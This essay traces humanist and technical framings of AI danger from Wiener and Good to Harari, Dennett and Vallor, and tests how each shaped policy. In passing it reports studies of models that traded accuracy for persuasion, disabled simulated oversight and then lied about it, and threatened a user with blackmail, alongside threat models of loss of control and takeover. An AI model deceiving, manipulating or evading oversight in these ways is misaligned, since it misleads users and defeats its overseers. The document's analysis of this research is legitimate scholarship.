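# Humanist and technical framings of AI danger and their influence on policy

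## Two ways of describing the danger, and how to test their influence

Warnings about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) fall into two broad families. In the humanist framing, AI endangers people chiefly through language, culture, relationships, trust and institutions. Its best-known advocates are historians, philosophers and religious thinkers. In the technical framing, AI endangers people chiefly because capable systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend and escape correction. This framing comes mostly from AI safety researchers. Lawmakers have heard both warnings and have begun to regulate AI. It is hard to establish which warning influenced them, and what it led them to do, partly because a single event can often serve as evidence for either.

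Persuasive chatbots are one example. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with a chatbot built on one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes. To make some of the models more persuasive, the team trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies, and the participant saw only the one predicted to shift their opinion most. In open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

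The selection step rewarded changed opinions, regardless of whether the claims were true. When the researchers explicitly told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This suggests the falsehoods were a by-product of making many factual claims. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and the more claims they made, the more they got wrong.

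A historian who worries about public conversation will focus on the citizens, who argue with a tireless partner, change their minds and come away with more false beliefs than they started with. If this happens often enough, they may stop trusting what they read at all. A safety researcher will be more concerned that developers optimised the system to change opinions and made it less accurate, which they presumably didn't want. The researcher will ask whether the developers would have noticed without large-scale fact-checking, whether they could train the habit out, and whether a more capable system could use the same skill on the people supervising it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts published in February 2026, raises both concerns in one passage, which says that manipulative content could erode public trust in information and help AI systems evade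 oversight.

The safety researcher's reading is a bit of a stretch, since the experimenters had told these models to persuade. Both readings also need to account for the size of the effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that recruited 3,160 US voters to use a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open argument with a chatbot. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. Forty percent of the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features to steer conversations towards economics. So the earlier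 experiments measured the effect of persuasive conversations that few people have in ordinary use.

### What a framing selects

The usual definition of framing comes from the political scientist Robert Entman. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame something is to select certain parts of a situation and make them prominent, and so to favour a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. In Entman's example, American reporters during the cold war picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side.

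What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Seventy-two percent chose the safer programme when they read that it would save 200 people, but 22 percent chose it when they read that 400 people would die. The facts were identical, but most people did not work out for themselves the half that the description left out.

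Scholars disagree on how to define framing, as de Vreese and Lecheler point out in *Framing Theory*. For AI danger, it is enough to define a framing narrowly, as a way of describing a problem that selects its cause, victims and remedy. The table also has a row for the kind of evidence advocates usually offer.

| | Humanist framing | Technical framing |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Machines that speak fluently, imitate people and form bonds with them | Training that leaves a capable system with a goal nobody intended |
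| Victims | Users, and the shared culture and institutions that depend on trust | Potentially everyone, including people who never touch AI |
| Evidence | History and philosophy, persuasion experiments, cases of emotional dependence | Theoretical argument, laboratory tests of deception and evasion, incidents |
| Remedy | Make machines identify themselves; limit imitation and manipulation | Test and monitor models; keep shutdown working; slow or stop the riskiest training |

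Some people hold both views. The evidence row is the weakest in both columns. On the humanist side, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes users who developed strong emotional dependence or delusions, and some who took their own lives, after long interactions with chatbots, though investigations of those cases were still under way. It also found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread outside the laboratory. On the technical side, the same report describes experiments in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, found scenarios in which people lose control of AI only weakly plausible, but still recommended that governments keep monitoring for the factors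 that could lead to them. Advocates of either framing are therefore asking lawmakers to act before there is proof, which gives the way they describe the problem unusual weight.

### Why AI-ethics research is a third tradition

Research on bias, fairness, accountability and other present harms, usually called AI ethics, belongs to neither framing. Since 2018 it has had two main conferences, one on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT) and one on AI, ethics and society (AIES). *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from those conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics papers focused on injustice and tangible harm, while the safety papers focused on risks anticipated from growing capabilities. The two groups overlapped, notably on transparency and the weakness of existing governance.

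Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe safety and ethics researchers as disagreeing about why AI systems fail. Safety researchers often blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame the social arrangements around the system, which carry old inequities into software and scale them up.

AI-ethics researchers and humanist critics have different problems in mind, so sorting everyone into engineers and non-engineers would wrongly group them together. If a hiring program scored women below equally qualified men, an AI-ethics researcher would want an audit, an explanation and somebody to hold responsible. The humanist framing adds little here, because no applicant has talked with the program or grown fond of it. A companion chatbot is a conversational product for friendship, romance or emotional support.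 Humanist critics worry that such a product will slowly take the place of its users' friends, which could happen even if it treated every user equally well and easily passed a fairness audit.

The humanist and ethics traditions overlap, since many ethicists also write about manipulation. But anyone who merges them will credit a law against discriminatory algorithms to warnings about language and trust, when researchers who measured error rates may have brought it about. They will also misread the two studies just described, which compare safety with ethics and so don't measure the distance between safety researchers and humanists.

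### Terms that travel between research and law

An AI system is misaligned when what it pursues differs from what its developers or users intend. Misalignment can be trivial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail and hacking. The system was misaligned because nobody had intended that output, but the incident involved no loss of control.

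Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The international report distinguishes an active form, in which systems undermine oversight, from a passive one, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes much of the literature for never defining control, and defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control of things they care about, such as the food supply or the quality of their friendships, even if every AI system obeys its operator and AI remains far below superintelligence. The paper cites work on gradual disempowerment, in which the economy, culture and the state each drift away from human preferences without any machine seizing power. A humanist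 could accept nearly all of this, which brings the two framings close together. But the wider definition covers so much that "loss of control" no longer refers specifically to the technical worry.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of human power over the future. Some researchers think misaligned AI could lead to loss of control, which could then lead to a catastrophe on that scale. Each step needs its own argument, and experts disagree about how likely the later steps are.

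Superintelligence ordinarily means AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, but legislators do not always use the word that way. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, US Congress members Sanders and Casar apply the term to any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. A machine only as good as people would therefore count as superintelligent. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti's (2026) Associated Press report on the bill, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the test as *exceeding* human cognitive ability, a difference in wording that could decide whether a given model is legal.

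A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers often use the amount of computation that went into training the model instead. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which legal duties apply. Developers can calculate whether a model exceeds the threshold, but the threshold goes out of date. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a threshold set at that figure would not have covered them.

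### Four tests of influence

A rule can resemble a framing without being influenced by it. Four questions help to distinguish influence from resemblance. The Sanders and Casar bill is a convenient test case, though it is a bill rather than a law, and Cappelletti reported in September 2026 that it was unlikely to pass.

Timing is the easiest to check. An idea that came after the draft cannot have shaped it, so timing can rule out a framing's influence. It can hardly ever confirm that influence, because a broad idea may be much older than the bill. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing, were already raising the loss of control, so the technical framing passes the test for practically any modern AI bill. Timing works better for narrow ideas, such as a specific number of operations or an unusual phrase, because a historian can usually date their first appearance.

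Another test is wording, meaning whether the text uses a framing's distinctive terms. Entman notes that frames can be seen in the presence or absence of certain keywords and stock phrases. The agency that Sanders and Casar propose would supervise the removal of capabilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". That phrase comes from safety research, and it is hard to imagine a drafter arriving at it from worries about loneliness or propaganda. "Manipulation", "trust" and "safety" are much poorer clues, because everyone uses them. Wording can show that a vocabulary reached the drafters, but not whether it changed what they wanted. Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced the audience. The test is also less useful once a term is widely accepted. Entman reports the sociologist William Gamson's observation that people who use a different term then lose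 credibility. By then even opponents have adopted the accepted term, so it no longer shows who introduced it. The test can also miss influence, because a drafter may turn a philosopher's worry into legal prose that leaves no trace of its origin.

The test of route is whether an identifiable person or group carried the idea to the people who wrote the rule. Good evidence would be a witness whose proposal appears in the next draft, or a memo that already contains the clause. The Sanders and Casar bill has endorsements from employees of leading AI companies, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. These endorsements show an alliance, but not whether any of those employees suggested part of the text. Even a well-documented route may not show influence, because politicians tend to consult people who already agree with them, and the adviser may have supplied arguments for a decision they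 would have made anyway. The lack of a known route proves little, since private meetings often leave no public record.

The last test, which is the hardest and probably the most important, is whether some other cause would have produced the same rule. A requirement that chatbots identify themselves as machines fits the humanist framing, but it also fits ordinary consumer protection, whose officials object to sellers deceiving buyers about anything. Nobody can rerun history without the humanist framing, so the nearest substitute is to compare places that had the same rival cause but different advocates, or to go through a rule clause by clause and see which parts the rival cause fails to explain. For example, Sanders and Casar, both progressive legislators, might want to slow a rich and powerful industry because of jobs or corporate power. That would explain their bill's pause on advanced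 AI development, and perhaps its penalties of up to 20 years in prison, but not its shutdown commands. Even where a rival cause explains every clause, the framing may have brought the rule sooner or won it a few more votes, but nobody could tell that from the text alone.

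## How one concern became two, 1950 to 2022

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had both the humanist and the technical worries. His work on an anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War led him and several colleagues to develop the study of feedback systems, which he named cybernetics. Bynum recounts in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* that Wiener soon began to write and lecture about its social and ethical consequences. In his autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), Wiener described deciding to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity".

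Wiener's early warnings were about work. In an unpublished essay of 1949, which Markoff later described in the New York Times, he predicted "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories adopted the new machines without changing how they valued human beings. A year later, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he told general readers to expect demand for purely repetitive factory labour to end abruptly. He called trade union officials "totally unprepared" for questions about the very existence of labour, in a passage reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*. In these texts the machines do what their owners want, and the danger comes from what the owners value.

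By the end of the decade, Wiener had a different danger in mind. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), first given as a lecture to a scientific committee on human welfare and then printed in *Science*, he disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. His main evidence was a checkers program at IBM. Programs of this kind scored possible moves by weighing factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then adjusted the weights based on which games they won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the program could beat the person who had written it, using a strategy that nobody had chosen.

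Wiener then argued that a machine's speed may make human criticism come too late, because the machine may finish a task before anyone understands how it is doing it. People could still be able to switch the machine off but not know when to do so. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about his body's position. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner by making more bottles than he can sell. In another, a machine trained on war games wins on points but sacrifices national survival. He therefore wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

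Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, disagreed. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he replied in Science that September, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer had specified. This doesn't really answer Wiener. The bottle factory can ruin its owner by following its instruction too literally, without a will of its own. The subsidiary intentions are also a likely source of trouble, since nobody inspects each of them in advance. Samuel's insistence that responsibility stays with people is more convincing.

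Samuel never accepted Wiener's view of the danger. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". In the same drafts, he quoted Wiener's 1952 view that machines endangered people only by embodying "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener therefore changed his mind during the 1950s, perhaps partly because of Samuel's own program.

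Wiener's last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), discussed control, ethics and religion together. He criticised people who hand a decision to a machine to escape responsibility for it. He also wrote that the future would be a demanding struggle, "not a comfortable hammock" where robot slaves wait on their owners (quoted in The Marginalian, 2019).

### From the intelligence explosion to a research agenda

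The technical framing has another root that owes less to Wiener. I. J. Good was a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing. In 1960 IBM asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network, and he came to think that such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) combined a theory of memory and meaning, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb, with a short argument for an "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which would set off the explosion. He first presented these ideas at a conference on biocommunications in 1962 and a meeting of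 electrical engineers in 1963, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

Good was hopeful, and wrote in his opening sentence that human survival depended on building such a machine early. But Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the argument usually drop its final condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat also found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make a machine takeover impossible to prevent. Wiener's operators lose control because they are slow, and they might do better next time, but if Good was right about the explosion, people might not get another chance.

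For decades this remained speculation. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) dates more formal work to the 2000s, beginning with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who never attended college. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky drew on decision theory and Bayesian probability, and wrote for mailing lists of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to radically enhance human beings. Between 2000 and 2003 he came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later stopped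 trying to hasten advanced AI and worked on making it safe, though Burden and colleagues could not establish exactly when this change happened.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, brought the argument to a mass audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). He treated an advanced AI as a rational agent pursuing a goal, and argued that high intelligence is compatible with practically any goal. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the book grew out of one chapter of a planned work on catastrophic risks. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who later became head of OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject.

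Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) for machine-learning researchers. Roytburg and Miller credit the paper with turning the philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda of five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended job), supervision of systems too complex to check closely, safe exploration, and reliability in unfamiliar conditions. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase. Amodei and colleagues wrote that researchers could discuss such accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. Even people who thought superintelligence was nonsense could work on all five problems, and that probably did more for the field's standing in computer science than any argument about extinction.

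### Critics of what machines do to people

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, started from the opposite prediction to Good's. In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he argued that AI was stagnating in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Programs searched through explicit possibilities, while people notice what matters at the edge of their attention and separate the essential from the accidental without listing either. He drew on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he also warned that people might come to think of themselves as computers, and wrote that the risk was subintelligent human beings rather than superintelligent machines.

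The AI laboratories reacted badly. Seymour Papert of MIT answered the RAND paper with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, whose chapter "Liars?" includes a section headed "Norbert Wiener Exaggerates". Dreyfus's warning about people doesn't depend on his forecast, which has held up poorly. Computers now do all four of those things very well, although they mostly learned from examples instead of following the explicit rules he criticised.

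Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had better evidence for a similar warning. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements back into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. A group of psychiatrists proposed that a computer might one day treat several hundred patients an hour. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), written for both colleagues and the public, Weizenbaum argued that some jobs require respect, understanding and love, and that people should not give those jobs to a computer even if it could do them. He also quoted Wiener's 1960 article on criticism that comes too late, and applied the point to institutions whose computer systems nobody understood any longer. He argued that decisions in these institutions rest on rules that nobody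 knows and that have become immune to change.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence," reviewed Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* under the title "An Unreasonable Book." He replied that a computer psychotherapist would be moral if it cured people, but that computer science wasn't capable of producing one. McCarthy was concerned with whether the program worked. Weizenbaum thought a working program would be worse because more people would use it, and no trial of its effectiveness could have settled the matter.

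Later critics applied the worry to the internet. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer, drew on his years in Silicon Valley to argue that people lower their own standards to make software seem intelligent, so a machine could pass as human because its users had diminished themselves. Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School studied corporate documents, patents and interviews for *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argued that technology companies take records of people's behaviour, use them to predict what people will do, and profit from steering that behaviour.

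The historian Yuval Noah Harari reached a much larger public with *Homo Deus*, which appeared in English in 2016. He drew on biology and behavioural economics to argue that intelligence was separating from consciousness. He thought that if algorithms that feel nothing came to know people better than people know themselves, people would let the algorithms decide for them and abandon the liberal belief that authority rests on individual choice. *Homo Deus* also retells the technical scenario, with a superintelligence that destroys humanity in order to calculate pi, but most of its argument concerns people who give up authority willingly. Language became central to Harari's warnings only from 2023.

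### Why the two groups stayed apart

Good and Dreyfus already disagreed in 1965 about whether machines would ever think. Neither side then had an institute or a rich patron, so institutions cannot have caused the original split, though they help explain why it lasted.

Humanist critics mostly had university posts or publishers, and wrote as individuals. The technical researchers needed donors because few universities wanted the work. Peter Thiel's $100,000 matching challenge supported Yudkowsky's institute in 2005 and 2006. In 2005 the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) records that Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute in 2015. That January, the Future of Life Institute and MIRI held a conference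 in Puerto Rico, which *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls a landmark. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar), granted MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $7.7 million in 2020. No donor built a comparable field around Weizenbaum or Lanier. The closest equivalent was the Center for Humane Technology, which took that name in 2018 and campaigned mainly about social media.

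The money paid for a separate intellectual community, which *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes as recruiting and arguing through online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. As late as 2021, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* found that AI safety had workshops at the big machine-learning conferences but no conference of its own. Researchers often published preprints or posted on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes the AI professor David Krueger, who says most academics regarded the field until quite recently as "very fringe". Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, since renamed, so the publication's criticism of the field is more credible than praise would be.

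The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The Singularity Institute wrote that it wanted "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling", by which it meant deriving consequences from stated assumptions. By that standard, Weizenbaum's story about his secretary is an anecdote. A humanist could answer that the conclusions depend mostly on the assumptions, and that nobody had observed a superintelligence. The technical writers also told stories. Bostrom's best-known argument is a fable about a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips, and Wiener had explained unintended goals with the sorcerer's apprentice and the "Monkey's Paw".

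Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, critics of the technical researchers, prefer an ideological explanation. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents their argument that the drive to build human-level AI comes from a family of beliefs, including transhumanism and effective altruism, with roots in eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the argument to AI safety. The transhumanist part has some basis. Bostrom belonged to the Extropians, an online transhumanist community, and Yudkowsky posted his early plans to their mailing list. This helps explain why people so afraid of superintelligence had once wanted it built, which funding alone doesn't explain. The link to eugenics is harder to see in the content of the research, such as a paper that uses the example of a robot knocking over a vase.

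### People who crossed over

Bostrom belonged to the technical group even though he was a philosopher and his institute was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, so academic discipline does not explain the division. He had also studied mathematics, AI and computational neuroscience, and he relied on outside donors. A former assistant director told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Relations broke down and the institute closed in 2024. The case is consistent with the institutional explanation if "institution" means an organisation's funders and standards rather than the department it belongs to.

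Weizenbaum's book is harder to explain by his employer or training, because he worked at MIT, one of the centres of AI research, and had written one of the field's most famous programs. He belongs among the humanists because he asked which jobs a machine should have and paid attention to users. This explanation also fits Lanier, another programmer, better than one based on institutions.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, comes closest to reuniting Wiener's concerns. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, with Open Philanthropy as its main funder. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) quotes Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine. The link to Wiener was partly a rediscovery. A LessWrong post titled *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* remarks on how much the article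 overlaps with the forum's themes, as if the poster had found the article by chance.

Russell also thought that social media algorithms built to maximise clicks had learned to make users more predictable by changing their preferences. Zuboff described much the same harm but blamed the companies' business model, while Russell blamed a badly chosen objective. His remedy was to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them, whereas Weizenbaum would have asked whether a machine should be doing the job at all.

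## The humanist argument about language and trust

The New York Times essay that began Harari's turn to language appeared in March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, called language the operating system of human culture and warned that AI could now hack it. Harari's co-authors, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, had founded the Center for Humane Technology, and the three described social media as humanity's first contact with AI, which humanity lost. A month later Harari, in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, made a fuller case alone in The Economist. His book *Nexus* (2024) then worked it into a history of information networks since the Stone Age. Harari argues mostly through examples, but the steps are roughly these:

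1. Large numbers of strangers can cooperate because they believe the same stories, for instance about gods, nations, money and rights.
2. Stories consist of language.
3. AI can now produce language as well as most people do, and can form intimate ties with them.
4. AI is an agent, which makes decisions and has new ideas, whereas earlier inventions were tools.
5. Institutions that consist of words can therefore pass out of human hands, without a machine ever using force.

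The first premise is much older than the rest. Klein (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump’s Core Delusion*, describes cooperation as the one major topic of all Harari's best-selling books. A person alone would lose a fight with a bear, but people who cooperate can run a modern society. Money is probably the clearest example. Banknotes are just coloured paper, and more than 90 percent of money isn't even paper, but people accept it because they believe what bankers and finance ministers tell them about it.

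The third premise was new in 2023. Harari supported it with the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after announcing in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Harari thought Lemoine was probably wrong, but he asked what else a chatbot could get people to do if someone would risk a well-paid job for one. Social media companies had competed for attention, and he expected the next competition to be over intimacy, which he considered a far better weapon for changing minds. He also argued that in online political debates, people gain nothing by trying to change a bot's declared opinions, while the bot can keep refining its messages until one works.

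To support the fourth premise, Harari usually compares AI with older inventions. *Yuval Noah Harari* (Jiménez Barca, 2026) records his example of a knife, which cannot decide whether to cut salad or kill someone. An armed drone with AI could decide which building to hit. Harari's evidence that AI can also invent is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a Go champion in 2016 with a style of play that humans had not developed. The printing press and the radio spread ideas but did not create any. His vocabulary has shifted a little. *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) reports that in September 2023 he was still calling AI the first *tool* that can make decisions by itself.

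The conclusion doesn't follow yet. People act on the words of a judge or a central banker because of the position that person holds, and a chatbot doesn't gain such a position by writing fluently. A chatbot can't create money by describing it, and a statute it writes, however flawless, has no force until a parliament passes it.

Harari answers in *Nexus* that people are giving AI systems those positions. Gardels, in *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*, reports Harari's comparison with a tax lawyer, who would be helpless on the savannah but inside the American legal system has more power than all the world's lions. AI "bureaucrats" in hospitals, schools and armies would gain power in the same way, even if each one understood only its own narrow task. The argument therefore also assumes that people will give AI systems authority inside institutions. This seems likely enough, but it is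 a claim more about administrators than about language, and Weizenbaum had already emphasized it in 1976.

### Institutions that correct themselves

Harari's proposed responses have varied. The New York Times essay called on world leaders to buy time and upgrade their institutions, but Mollman (2023), in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’*, noted that the essay offered no specific ideas for laws. In The Economist, Harari asked for safety checks before release, run by an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, and for a rule that AI must disclose that it is AI. By September 2023, as Taylor reported, he also wanted to deny bots freedom of speech and to tax large AI investments to pay for regulation.

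*Nexus* proposes a more general remedy, which Harari calls self-correcting mechanisms, the means by which an institution finds and admits its own mistakes. Elections let voters remove a failed government, appeal courts overturn verdicts, and scientific journals reward researchers for showing that a colleague got something wrong. Harari contrasts these with churches that treat a sacred text as infallible and dictatorships that silence their critics. In his account, science advanced because its institutions rewarded people for exposing errors. The free flow of information wasn't enough, since early printers sold a manual for hunting witches much more successfully than Copernicus's book on the planets. He concludes that no rulebook can anticipate everything AI will do, so societies need institutions with the staff and authority to catch errors as they appear.

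This remedy is sensible, and most safety researchers would support it, but correction takes time. Harari told his audience in September 2023 that industrial societies had needed a century or more of failed experiments, including Nazism and European imperialism, before they somehow got things right. He told Gardels that if people discovered a big mistake in AI after a couple of years, they could not shut down every army, health service and school system that relied on it.

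The remedy is also vulnerable to the danger it is meant to contain, since courts, newspapers and elections depend on words and on people trusting them. It also conflicts with the most dramatic passage of the New York Times essay, in which Harari and colleagues imagine a curtain of illusions that people could never tear away or even notice. No journal or court will correct illusions that nobody can notice. Harari can't really hold both views, and the claim about the curtain would be easier to give up.

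### Counterfeit people

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, reached a similar conclusion without a theory of civilisation. His Atlantic essay *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (Dennett, 2023) begins with counterfeit money. Societies have always punished counterfeiters severely because forged notes damage the trust that lets strangers trade. AI now lets anyone make counterfeit people, who can pass as real online. Dennett called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted to outlaw both making them and passing them along.

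Daniel Dennett thought that "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass as human, would easily fool people because of a habit he had studied for decades and called the intentional stance. People treat a thing as though it had beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do, and anything that talks sensibly triggers the habit, even in experts. He thought the harm would spread beyond those who are fooled, because honest people would have to test their friends and relatives with trick questions. He also warned that counterfeit people could manipulate the informed consent of the governed, on which democracy depends, on behalf of whoever controls them.

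Dennett modelled his proposal on the EURion constellation, a pattern that stops scanners and photocopiers from copying banknotes. He proposed that AI companies put a similar watermark in their systems' output and that phones and televisions display a warning when they detect it. He wanted severe penalties for anyone who removed the mark, and strict liability for AI companies, so that victims would not have to prove negligence or bad intent. He added that it would be reassuring to know that executives risked life in prison.

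The analogy fails at an important point, because the EURion pattern is on genuine notes and a forgery is worse without it, whereas Dennett's watermark would be on the fake, which would be better without it. A watermark in text is also easy to remove, because a second program can reword the text. Dennett wanted harsh penalties because he expected people to try this, but penalties deter an identifiable company much more effectively than an anonymous swindler abroad. Marking the genuine article would be closer to how currency works, but people would then have to prove that they were human and give up some anonymity.

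Some philosophers thought Dennett had contradicted his own theory. Readers of Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* asked how he could call a chatbot counterfeit when, on his theory, a system has beliefs to the extent that attributing them helps predict its behaviour. Others replied that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person, and that even if a machine has something like beliefs, it should not pose as a human being. The reply seems right, because a forged banknote is counterfeit for being passed off as money, even though the paper is real.

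The same point limits what Dennett's proposal can do. A companion chatbot that says it is a machine isn't counterfeit, but its user may become attached to it anyway. Lemoine knew that LaMDA was a computer program. Harari's worry about intimacy therefore remains even with full disclosure, although disclosure is the first regulation he proposed.

### A mirror, or an alien

Harari calls AI an alien intelligence, but Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, argues nearly the reverse in *The AI Mirror* (2024). Companies train their models on an enormous record of what people have written and done, and the models reproduce its patterns, including its prejudices. A mirror shows an image of a face without containing a second face, and for Vallor a chatbot shows an image of thought in much the same way. She fears that people will mistake this image for a mind wiser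 than their own and let it tell them what to do next, but she doesn't expect AI to rebel.

Vallor argues that AI is a poor guide for people who need to change, because it reflects the past. She draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that human beings have to make themselves by choosing what to become. Judgement and courage are skills that people keep only by using them, so someone who always asks a machine may lose the ability to answer alone.

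Vallor therefore accepts the worry about institutions but rejects the fourth premise. AlphaGo is a problem for her, because a mirror should not show moves that nobody has made. She could answer that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can test a new move by playing, while nobody can score a way of life like that. She would then keep her claims about ethics and politics, which matter most to her, but give up the idea that AI can only reflect what people have done.

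The Catholic Church came to the subject largely through its teaching on work. Pope Leo XIV signed his encyclical, a formal letter of teaching, on 15 May 2026. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its theme as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence" and notes that the date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended industrial workers and set out what employers owed them. The choice of date puts AI in a tradition concerned with owners and labour, closer to Wiener's warnings of 1949 than to Harari's essays.

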